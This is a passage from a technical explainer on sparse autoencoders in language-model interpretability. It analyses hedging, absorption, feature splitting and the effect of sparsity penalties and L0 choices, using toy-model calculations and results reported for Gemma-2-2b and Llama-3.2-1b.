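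At the first pair of rates, a latent along the parent alone would have an average error of 0.10, all of it from inputs with both features. Mixing in 0.30 of the child lowers the average to 0.07. The error falls from 1 to 0.45 on each input with both features and rises from 0 to 0.08 on inputs with only the parent. Small amounts of mixing are especially worthwhile, because mixing in a small amount $t$ of the child reduces the error by about $2t$ when both features fire but adds only about $t^2$ when the parent fires alone.

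An L1 penalty barely changes this result. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $t$ moves from 0.303 to 0.306 at the first pair of rates and from 0.847 to 0.851 at the second. The researchers also saw no visible change in the minimum when they plotted the loss at coefficients of 0 and 0.1. An L0 penalty would have no effect, because the latent fires on the same inputs for every mixture considered here.

The calculation also explains the four single-latent experiments if we allow offsets, which let the autoencoder place its reconstructions along any line, not just one through the origin. The line with the lowest squared error passes through the average input and follows the direction of greatest variance. We therefore replace $M$ with the covariance matrix, which measures variation around the average. When the penalty is negligible, the calculation predicts a share of 0.25 for the child in the parent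 and child experiment, close to the quarter we observed, and 0.23 for the second feature in the positively correlated experiment. The covariance and the mixing are both zero for independent features and both negative for anti-correlated ones.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier concept with two variants, $g + cu$ and $g - cu$. When the variants were equally common, the best single latent pointed along the shared direction $g$. If $g + cu$ accounts for 90% of the concept's appearances and $c = 0.5$, the best single latent points along $g + 0.43u$, close to that variant's direction of $g + 0.5u$. The latent still fires on the rare variant but reconstructs it poorly. Someone who looked only at the latent's decoder direction might conclude that the dictionary had already split the concept and left out the rare variant.

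Squaring the error is an important part of the cause. In the forum post, the researchers compared squared and unsquared error when the parent fired alone on 35% of inputs and with the child on 20%. By the formula above, squared error is lowest at $t = 0.45$, but the unsquared error was lowest at the pure parent. Squaring gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones, so it favors a latent slightly wrong on many inputs over one badly wrong on a few. But when the child was present on most of the parent's firings, the unsquared error was also lowest near the merged direction.

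### Following the pair as the dictionary grows

Suppose the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and we add a second latent to the dictionary. The table below gives the average loss over all inputs at $\lambda = 0.1$, including the effect of the small shortfall in activation. Decoder directions have unit length. The encoder and decoder columns omit lengths and offsets.

| Dictionary | First latent's encoder | First latent's decoder | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
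|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, parent only | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 0.1010 | 0.0380 | 0.1390 |
| One latent, hedged | $f_1 + 0.31f_2$ | $f_1 + 0.31f_2$ | 0.0707 | 0.0392 | 0.1099 |
| Two latents, separate | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 0.0013 | 0.0475 | 0.0488 |
| Two latents, absorbed | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1$ | 0.0010 | 0.0421 | 0.0431 |

With only one latent, hedging raises the penalty slightly but reduces the squared error by more, so the loss falls. Once a second latent can reconstruct the child, the child component in the first latent's decoder direction no longer helps when both features fire, and it still adds error when the parent fires alone. The first latent's decoder direction therefore returns to $f_1$.

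The L1 penalty then favors absorption, as in the earlier two-latent construction. The second latent's decoder direction becomes $f_1 + f_2$, and the first latent stays off when both features fire. Nearly all of absorption's advantage over separate latents comes from the penalty.

Before the addition, hedging changes the first latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction, so the latent reconstructs some of the child even when the child is absent. After the addition, absorption changes only the encoder and leaves the decoder correct, so the latent misses inputs on which the parent is present. Absorption also requires one feature to depend on the other, at least approximately, whereas any correlation can cause hedging.

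Absorption gets worse in a wider dictionary, which has room for more child latents that can absorb their parents. But shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption increases hedging, because more features are left to mix into existing latents. Training a small part of a larger dictionary to reconstruct inputs on its own also increases hedging.

Hedging also affects which concept splits next, because it reduces the benefit of giving the child its own latent. At these rates, adding the child's latent lowers the loss by 0.067, while adding one for an unrelated missing feature that also fires on 10% of inputs would lower it by 0.090. If only one more latent were available, even an unrelated feature that fired on 7.5% of inputs would get it before the child.

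The effect is larger when the child usually accompanies the parent. If the two rates are swapped, the child fires on 30% of inputs, but an unrelated feature that fires on 5% would still be a better use of the next latent. The earlier ranking by frequency therefore overstates how soon a closely correlated feature, such as the most common special case of a general concept, gets its own latent.

### Measuring hedging in language models

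In a language model we cannot compare a latent with the true features, but we can add latents and see how the existing ones change. If an existing latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the existing latent should lose that feature's direction. The researchers looked for this change in the decoder because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged.

They begin with a trained dictionary of $L$ latents and make two copies. One copy receives $N$ new latents, and both train on the same additional text, so that any systematic difference between them comes from the new latents. For each original latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be its decoder direction in the extended copy minus its decoder direction in the other copy, with both at unit length. The *hedging degree* is

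$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\| - \|\text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\|\Big).$$

The first term is the length of the change's projection onto the span of the new latents' decoder directions. The second is the same quantity for $N$ random directions, which corrects for the overlap that noise would produce. A value above zero means that, on average, the existing latents changed along the new latents' directions more than expected by chance.

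The researchers applied this measure to autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, then checked the results with autoencoders trained on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million.

Dictionary width had the largest effect on the hedging degree, which fell sharply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and it did not reach zero even in the widest.

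The average number of active latents (L0) mattered less. BatchTopK autoencoders were tested at L0 values from about 5 to 200, and they had somewhat more hedging when L0 was very low. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that a very low L0 can also mix features in wide dictionaries. BatchTopK autoencoders also had more hedging than those with an L1 penalty. The researchers who compared them suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the single-latent experiment. The choice of layer made no large difference.

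The measure itself probably causes part of the decline with width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50% but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the wide dictionary, most existing latents are unrelated to any of the new ones, and their small changes lower the average. The value also depends on $N$. For one dictionary of 8,192 latents, it kept rising until the researchers added about 250. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing autoencoders of the same width than for estimating how much of a typical latent is mixed.

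An experiment in the forum post avoids part of this problem by measuring how much of the change in the existing latents lies in the space spanned by the new ones, instead of the size of the change. The researchers started with 64 latents for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and added 64 at a time until there were 512, training each width on the same 600 million tokens. The share was between 40% and 50%, compared with about 2% for a space spanned by 64 random directions. This is strong evidence that the new latents take over directions that the old ones had represented. The share fell as the dictionary grew, in line with the other results, but a 512-latent dictionary is far narrower than the dictionaries researchers normally use.

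The decoder offset is less clear evidence. If it also contains features without latents, as in the independent toy case, it should shrink as the dictionary gains latents. In dictionaries grown from the same starting point, it shrank until they had about 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew again. The researchers guess that removing many small, unrelated components eventually resembles adding random vectors, but they say they are very uncertain. In the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, the offset generally kept shrinking up to a million latents, but it also varied with L0 for reasons they could not explain.

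### A latent for links in web pages

To see hedging in practice, the researchers trained an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2b, then added a single latent. After further training, the new latent fired on references in a web page's HTML code to CSS files, which control the page's appearance.

They then looked for the existing latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction. It fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that describes how a linked file relates to the page. Many "rel" attributes introduce CSS files, but others introduce icons or other resources. The researchers therefore read the pair as a broad feature and a more specific one, and they would expect strong hedging in such a pair.

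The example fits their account, but it also fits ordinary splitting. If one variant of a concept gets its own latent, the concept's broad latent can specialize in the other variant, which shifts its decoder direction along the new latent's direction. In the earlier example with $c = 0.5$, the component of this change along the new latent has length 0.29. For the hedged parent latent with a child share of 0.30, the corresponding length is only 0.17 after the child gets an absorbing latent.

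The hedging degree thus rises both when a latent loses a separate feature and when it narrows to one part of its own concept. In both cases, the narrow dictionary had forced the original direction to be a compromise. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether the "rel" latent still fires on CSS links after the addition or now fires only on the remaining kinds of link.

### When merging is not a mistake

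In the toy models, a merged latent is wrong because the experimenter added the two features separately. A language model may not keep correlated features separate. Shi and colleagues point out that we can call a merged latent an error only after specifying what it was supposed to recover. If the model itself merges two correlated features, a latent that does the same describes the model correctly, even if it does not match a list of the concepts in the text.

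Small networks do merge features in this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks with limited space give correlated features perpendicular directions when they can. When they can't, they place the directions as close together as possible, and with even less space they represent only the features' principal component. This is the direction of greatest variance, which a single latent also learns when it hedges. A network with too few dimensions and an autoencoder with too few latents can therefore learn the same mixture.

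More recent work suggests that overlap between features can be useful to a model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small models to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The models arranged features according to which ones fired together, so that active features reinforced one another instead of only interfering. In such a model, a latent that correctly represents one feature would also point partly towards the features that often fire with that one, so someone looking at a single trained dictionary could mistake it for a hedged latent.

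The experiments with added latents partly answer this objection. If a model had fully merged two features, its activations would vary only along the merged direction, and a new latent would have no separate part to take over. If the model had instead placed two distinct features close together, a correct latent for one should keep its direction when the other gets a latent. The existing latents in Gemma-2-2b did change, and much of the change was along the new latents' directions. So at least some latents in the narrow dictionary had combined directions along which the activations vary separately.

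That still does not show whether the model uses those directions as separate features. Testing this would require changing the activations along the child's direction alone and checking whether the effect on the model's predictions differs from that of a change along the parent's direction. For the "rel" latent, this could mean removing the CSS component and checking whether the model still predicts a link, but no longer a CSS file in particular. The researchers did not run this intervention, so their evidence that the dictionary mixes directions is stronger than their evidence that the mixture misrepresents the model.

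## Does the kind or strength of the sparsity penalty change what splits?

Hedging can also occur in a dictionary with a latent for every feature, if too few latents can fire at once. How strongly training favors mixed or composed latents then depends on the sparsity rule. Replacing two latents with one can lower the loss under L1, L0 and TopK, but by different amounts and on different inputs.

### One input with three active features

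Suppose an input contains three perpendicular features of strength 1. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and another has a composed latent for the first two and a separate latent for the third. The table gives each dictionary's loss on this input, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for L1 and a penalty of $\mu = 0.1$ per active latent for L0.

| Sparsity rule | Three separate latents | Composed latent and one other | Saving |
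|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.292 | 0.236 | 0.056 |
| L0 penalty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| TopK, $k = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier comparison for a single pair, merging removes part of the penalty under L1 and the full penalty for one active latent under L0. With TopK at $k = 3$, both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so merging gains nothing. At $k = 2$, the dictionary with separate latents has to leave out one feature, which adds that feature's squared length to the error. Merging the first two features makes room for the third, as Jin and colleagues argued.

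The three rules therefore favor merging different pairs. If two features have strengths $a$ and $b$ in a fixed ratio, a composed latent lowers the L1 penalty by about $\lambda(a + b - \sqrt{a^2+b^2})$. The saving is $0.59\lambda$ if both features have strength 1, but only $0.18\lambda$ if one of them has strength 0.2. An L0 penalty gives the same saving for both pairs. Under TopK, the saving depends on the strength of the feature that gets the freed place. If the third feature had strength 0.3, merging the other two would save 0.09 instead of 1. The saving also depends on how many other features are active, so merging helps with two features that usually appear among many others, but not with two that fire together just as often on otherwise empty inputs.

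BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents, behaves like an L0 penalty whose coefficient depends on how tight the limit is. If the weakest activation the limit keeps is $\theta$, a latent firing at that strength removes about $\theta^2$ of error, so the limit acts like a penalty of $\mu = \theta^2$ per active latent. This penalty falls towards zero once the limit leaves room for every active feature, whereas an L0 or L1 penalty with a fixed coefficient always rewards merging.

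A composed latent may also need an extra place in the dictionary. If there are only three latents and $k = 2$, the latent for the first feature can instead include a small component of the third. As with hedging in a narrow dictionary, this lowers the error when the third feature has no active latent of its own and raises it slightly on other inputs. The constraint here is the number of latents that can be active at once, rather than the total number.

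### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested how this shortage changes a dictionary whose width matches the number of features. Their smaller toy model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, a number they call the *true L0*. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

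A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started another autoencoder from this solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features two through five each gained a component of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When the researchers made the correlations negative, that component became negative, and when they removed the correlations, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as L0 was lowered further, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

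Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate the negative case with a latent for French poetry, which might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. Language has many such pairs, so a low L0 could add many small, meaningless components to a single latent.

Their larger model had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature fired on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. They trained autoencoders with 50 latents at three settings:

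- At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.
- At an L0 of 11, each latent matched one feature.
- At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

In the toy model from the post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, one common feature made each of 19 others twice as likely to fire, and the true L0 was about 5. At an L0 of 5, all 20 latents were correct. At 4, the common feature no longer had its own latent, and the latents for the other features had all taken in its direction. A stricter limit on active latents can therefore produce what looks like splitting, with narrower latents replacing a broad one and covering its inputs, even when the data and the dictionary width stay the same.

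### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

Training produces these mixtures because they lower the error. For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with mixed latents.

The first figure is easy to derive. On an average input, the correct dictionary leaves out six of the 11 active features. Feature strengths varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the limit drops the weakest features, so each missing one adds about 0.8 to the error. A mixed latent can partly reconstruct several features that are likely to be present, so it reduces the error from features that have no active latent.

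The comparison slightly favors the trained dictionary, because the correct dictionary has no decoder offset. An offset could add a little of each feature to every reconstruction, in proportion to how often the limit leaves that feature out. With these firing rates, that would probably lower 4.88 to a little over 4, so mixing still accounts for most of the difference.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the limit is too low. They consider a TopK autoencoder without offsets whose encoder rows equal its decoder directions. When latent $i$ fires on an input but an active feature $j$ is left out, mixing a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$'s direction into latent $i$ reduces the error on that input in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On inputs where no active feature is left out, the same change raises the error only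 in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the average error.

The proof does not explain every experimental result. It requires only that features sometimes fire together, so it predicts some positive mixing even for uncorrelated and negatively correlated features. The trained autoencoders showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. Their offsets probably explain the difference. As with a single hedged latent, an offset can account for how often a feature is present on average, so a latent helps only by representing departures from that average.

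The proof's condition also complicates the idea of a correct L0 for plain TopK. The correct dictionary stops being a local minimum as soon as *some* inputs have more than $k$ active features. If 11 features are active on average, many inputs have more than 11, so a TopK autoencoder with $k = 11$ should still mix some features. Raising $k$ to cover the inputs with the most active features would leave too many latents active on the rest. BatchTopK avoids this by using more latents on inputs with more active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK but did not test it separately.

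### Too many active latents

When the limit is too high, latents mix features for a different reason. In the 20-feature toy model, autoencoders with an L0 of 6 learned some slightly wrong latents, and at an L0 of 8 most latents were badly wrong, but the common feature did not spread systematically into the others. The post suggests that extra active latents allow several ways to reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so training can settle on any of them.

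A case with two features shows how. Suppose each input contains only one of two perpendicular features, but two latents may fire. The correct directions are $f_1$ and $f_2$. The directions $f_1 - \varepsilon f_2$ and $f_2 - \varepsilon f_1$ work equally well for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, because

$$f_1 = \frac{(f_1 - \varepsilon f_2) + \varepsilon(f_2 - \varepsilon f_1)}{1-\varepsilon^2},$$

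and the same holds for $f_2$ with the roles exchanged. The error is zero whichever $\varepsilon$ training reaches, so TopK does not favor the correct directions.

An L1 penalty favors the correct directions over the mixed ones. With directions of unit length, the two activations for the mixed directions add up to $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1.27 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, compared with 1 for the correct directions. An L0 penalty also favors the correct directions, because they need only one active latent and the mixed ones need two. Both penalties discourage this mixing but encourage composed latents whenever the features fire together, while a loose TopK limit does neither.

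One response is to combine a limit with a penalty. In *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), researchers train TopK autoencoders for ten epochs, then add a sparsity penalty for the remaining 40. They choose the penalty's coefficient to give the most interpretable latents without increasing the reconstruction error. This makes sense if many dictionaries reconstruct about equally well and the penalty only affects which of them training finds.

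*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tests another combination, which adds the reconstruction error at an L0 of 4 to the error at an L0 of 8. With equal weights, the common feature had its own latent again but still leaked into other latents. When the error at an L0 of 8 had 20 times the weight, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features, even though neither limit matched the true L0 of 5.

The L0 at which training starts also matters, even if it later reaches the correct value. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 during training. Autoencoders that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, even after 5,000 more steps at 11. Training apparently has difficulty leaving the solution that latents form when L0 is too low, but not the one they form when it is too high.

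### Is every point on the tradeoff curve equally valid?

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* identifies two assumptions behind these plots. The first is that lower error at the same L0 means a better autoencoder. The second is that any reasonably low L0 is valid, so a researcher can choose one based on how much reconstruction quality matters. Under the second assumption, lowering L0 would make fewer latents fire without changing what each latent represents.

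In the toy model, both assumptions fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the curve for the 50-feature data, and the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained ones at every L0 below 11, so someone choosing a dictionary by the plot would reject the correct one. At an L0 of 1, the trained dictionary had a much lower error than the correct one, although its latents had almost no recognisable relation to the features.

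*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) is an independent comparison that varies both the kind and strength of the sparsity rule. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained L1 and TopK autoencoders, all with 128 latents, on the network's activations. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The table gives averages over three runs.

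| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, $k = 6$ | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
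| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Within each method, autoencoders that reconstructed better recovered fewer features. Between methods, the number of active latents mattered more for recovery than whether L1 or TopK set that number. With nine or more active latents, L1 and TopK recovered similarly few features, although L1 had roughly five to ten times the reconstruction error of TopK. At about four active latents, TopK recovered more features, but the L1 autoencoders used slightly more latents, and recovery changes steeply with the number of active latents in that range.

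Much of the reconstruction gap arose because the L1 penalty shrinks activations. At about four active latents, Bal kept the same latents active and recalculated their activation strengths. This closed 91.2% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by 22.5%, compared with almost no change for TopK. The kind of penalty can therefore greatly affect reconstruction with little effect on which directions an autoencoder learns.

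Each of the 32 features was active on 5% of inputs, so an average input contained 1.6 of them. Bal tested only settings above this true L0, so the experiment provides no evidence about settings below it. Every feature was recovered at $k = 4$, so the decoder directions can be right even when L0 does not exactly match the true value. However, recovery by direction is a lenient test, because a latent can match a feature's direction but never fire when that feature is present. This happened with two of the 22 matching latents even in a well-trained autoencoder, and with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

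Tests against human labels also favor an intermediate L0. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) evaluates TopK autoencoders with 1,024 latents and $k$ from 8 to 128, trained on vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. On bird photographs, the latents matched the annotated concepts best at $k = 16$ and $k = 32$, and much less well at higher values. On everyday scenes, the match was stable up to $k = 32$ and then declined. These results come from image data and a single dictionary width, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that every point on the curve is equally good.

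### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents take in part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

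If two otherwise perpendicular latents of unit length contain components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of one shared feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, two components of 0.3 give a similarity of 0.09. Because the average uses absolute values, positive and negative mixtures both raise it.

In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 even when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same result.

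The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. As a separate check, they used more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can detect a known property from a few latents. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it fell steeply as L0 rose from low values and then stayed almost flat, with its lowest point in the flat region. In both models, probing worked best near an L0 of 200, where the steep part of the curve ends.

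This agreement supports the claim that a very low L0 harms a dictionary, but it is weaker evidence for a particular correct value, because someone has to identify the bend, and in Gemma's layer 5 the bend differs from the minimum that marked the true L0 in the toy model. Low-L0 dictionaries might also do badly at probing because they discard information, even if their latents do not mix features, but that cannot explain why probing also gets worse at higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where these exist.

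A single L0 may not suit every latent either. For layer 12 of Gemma, the researchers measured how strongly decoder directions overlapped with training activations. At an L0 of 750, most overlaps were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of overlaps had unusually large values. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

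The measure also reveals little about splitting. The two fine latents in the earlier example with $c = 0.5$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so splitting raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ even when it follows a real distinction. But a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and a family of ten fine latents accounts for only 45 of them. A researcher could use $c_{\text{dec}}$ to choose an L0 without learning which concepts had split.

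From these experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Most public dictionaries they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, had a reported L0 below 100, while they estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250. The survey includes dictionaries for other models and layers, but the estimates come from a few layers of two small models. The conclusion is therefore plausible for similar Gemma dictionaries but is an extrapolation for most others.

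### Separating the penalty, L0 and width

The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ is not a reliable stand-in for L0. If activation vectors become ten times longer, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 but the L1 penalty only by a factor of ten, so $\lambda$ has to be ten times larger to produce the same dictionary. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which studies changes in a model's activations after fine-tuning, gives an example. Before the researchers rescaled the activations, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 left 2,957 latents active on average. After rescaling, a $\lambda$ of 0.08 left 43, and a larger $\lambda$ of 0.12 left more, at 53.

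The penalty's effect also depends on the autoencoder's design. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use one part of the encoder to determine which latents fire and another to determine how strongly. Applying the L1 penalty only to the first part removed the shrinkage, which in ordinary autoencoders worsened as $\lambda$ rose. Their design needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. The incentive for composed latents should remain, however, because the L1 penalty on the first part is still smaller for one latent than for two.

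With JumpReLU, by contrast, a wide range of penalty coefficients can give the same L0. In the 50-feature toy model, L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over much of the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried. They credit the training method, but the data probably helped. Nearly all active features had strengths above 0.55, so a correct latent almost always removed at least 0.30 of error when it fired, and any smaller penalty per latent would have left it on. If features in a language model often fire very weakly, there is no such gap between active and inactive features, and L0 would change more gradually with the penalty.

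To compare methods fairly, researchers can adjust the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ until L0 reaches a chosen value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a controller that does this during training, because the relation between $\lambda$ and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. Matching L0 keeps differences in sparsity from confounding the comparison, but the chosen L0 may still not suit the dictionary's width.

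Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. $c_{\text{dec}}$ reached its minimum at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once, instead of at 11. The latents were cleanest there but still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own, because the narrow width caused hedging at any L0.

Widening a dictionary at a fixed $k$ can therefore also make $k$ too low. An L0 of about 8 would suit the dictionary with 25 latents but be too low for one with 50, which has more features to represent on each input. If broad latents disappeared in the wider dictionary, the new latents might have split them, or the low L0 might have spread them among other latents. Training each width at several values of L0 would help distinguish these explanations.

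Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. instead held $\lambda$ fixed across widths, so L0 could change as the dictionaries grew. Their results show what happens to concepts in larger dictionaries under the same penalty, but do not separate the effect of width from that of any change in L0.

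## Can a latent split when the data contain nothing finer?

In most of the earlier examples, a split followed structure in the data, such as the variants of a concept or a parent and its child. If the loss also favored splits without such structure, a family of fine latents would be weak evidence that the language model makes finer distinctions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested whether the loss favors such splits, using artificial data with exactly two groups.

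### Two clouds of points

Each input starts at $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ with equal probability, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions. Gaussian noise with variance 1 is added in every dimension, which spreads the inputs into two clouds. The noise is *isotropic*, meaning it spreads equally in all directions, so neither cloud contains subgroups. An input's position along $\mu$ identifies its cloud about 98% of the time.

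The obvious dictionary has two latents, one for each cloud, with decoder directions along $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders with two latents and found approximately this solution when the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ was between about 1 and 3. Both latents fired on almost every input when the penalty was weaker, and often neither fired when it was stronger.

To find how well this pair can do at every penalty, they searched for its lowest loss directly instead of relying on training. The symmetry of the data suggests encoder rows $k\mu$ and $-k\mu$, the same encoder offset $-\gamma$ for both latents, and no decoder offset, which leaves only $k$ and $\gamma$ to choose. They measured the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty on 100,000 samples for 20 values of $k$ and 100 values of $\gamma$, then picked the combination with the lowest total loss at each $\lambda$.

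### A rival built without training

The competing dictionary has 1,000 latents, and its construction involves no training:

1. Draw 1,000 vectors from the same distribution as the data and multiply them all by a small number $\beta$. These are the encoder rows.
2. Scale each row to unit length to get the latent's decoder direction.
3. Give every latent the same threshold, $\gamma \approx 2.35$, and leave out the decoder offset.
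4. For each $\lambda$, try 100 values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Each latent therefore points towards one randomly drawn input. A larger $\beta$ lets more latents pass the threshold. At $\beta = 0.1$, a normal approximation gives about 17 active latents on an average input, 15 from the input's own cloud and two from the other.

A trained autoencoder depends on its training set, so its success on one dataset would not show what happens with more data. The random dictionary is not trained, so it cannot overfit. Makelov and colleagues could estimate its average loss over the whole distribution by testing it on fresh samples. The best possible dictionary with 1,000 latents must do at least as well as the random one, so if the random one beats the pair, the best one does too, even with unlimited data.

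The random dictionary had a lower loss than the pair at every $\lambda$ compared, up to about 7. Above that, the pair fired on fewer than 2% of inputs. Makelov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with many latents on this data, which reliably learned solutions with many active latents across the values of $\lambda$ tried.

### Dividing the clouds or reconstructing noise?

The result shows that two latents are not enough to minimize the loss, but the extra latents could be reconstructing noise rather than dividing the two clouds into finer groups.

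The inputs are mostly noise. Their average squared length is 104, of which $\mu$ contributes 4 and the noise 100. The pair can reconstruct only the part along $\mu$, which accounts for at most 5 of the 104, including the noise in that direction. At $\lambda = 1$, the pair's best loss is about 100.8.

By a rough calculation, the random dictionary at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the squared error by about 29 and has a total loss of about 82. At least 24 of that reduction must come from noise, since only 5 is available along $\mu$. The individual latents also look little like subtypes of a cloud. Only about 4% of a decoder direction's squared length comes from $\mu$, and even the best-matching latent is usually about 70 degrees away from the input. The two sources of gain are harder to separate with stronger penalties, because latents that lean towards an input's own cloud are more likely to fire on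 it.

A different dictionary separates them exactly. Keep the two cloud latents and add two latents for each of the 99 directions perpendicular to $\mu$, one for positive noise and one for negative. If every latent has a threshold of $\lambda/2$, the contributions from different directions do not interfere. Each noise direction then lowers the average loss by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(|z| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)^2\right],$$

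where $z$ is the noise in that direction. The table gives the reductions from the starting loss of 104.

| $\lambda$ | Saved by the two cloud latents | Also saved by the 198 noise latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.23 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 4.52 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.237 |
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

This dictionary has a lower loss than the ideal pair at every $\lambda$, because Gaussian noise sometimes exceeds any threshold, however high. But the cloud latents keep the same directions and fire on the same inputs, so neither has split. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the loss without dividing the concept. This dictionary's latents also resemble the axes that Michaud and colleagues found when the points on a manifold varied in strength.

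The best dictionary may still divide the clouds, especially if it is very wide. Dorrell's account of when splitting stops implies that it would never stop here, because no two inputs in the Gaussian model point in the same direction. At $\lambda = 1$, a latent pointing exactly at each input would reduce the loss from 104 to about 9.9. That limit is far beyond any real dictionary, since it would take more than $10^{16}$ latents just to have one within 45 degrees of every direction in 100 dimensions.

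Data with less noise would test for splitting more directly. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the 198 noise latents would lower the loss by less than one ten-millionth at $\lambda = 1$. Any sizeable advantage for a wide dictionary would then have to come from dividing the clouds. Splitting each cloud in half along one noise direction would lower the loss by at most about 0.005, even if the encoder could tell the halves apart perfectly. The pair itself lowers it by about 2.26. Makelov and colleagues report results for only one noise level, at which any penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also nearly suppresses the signal.

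### Does noise count as finer structure?

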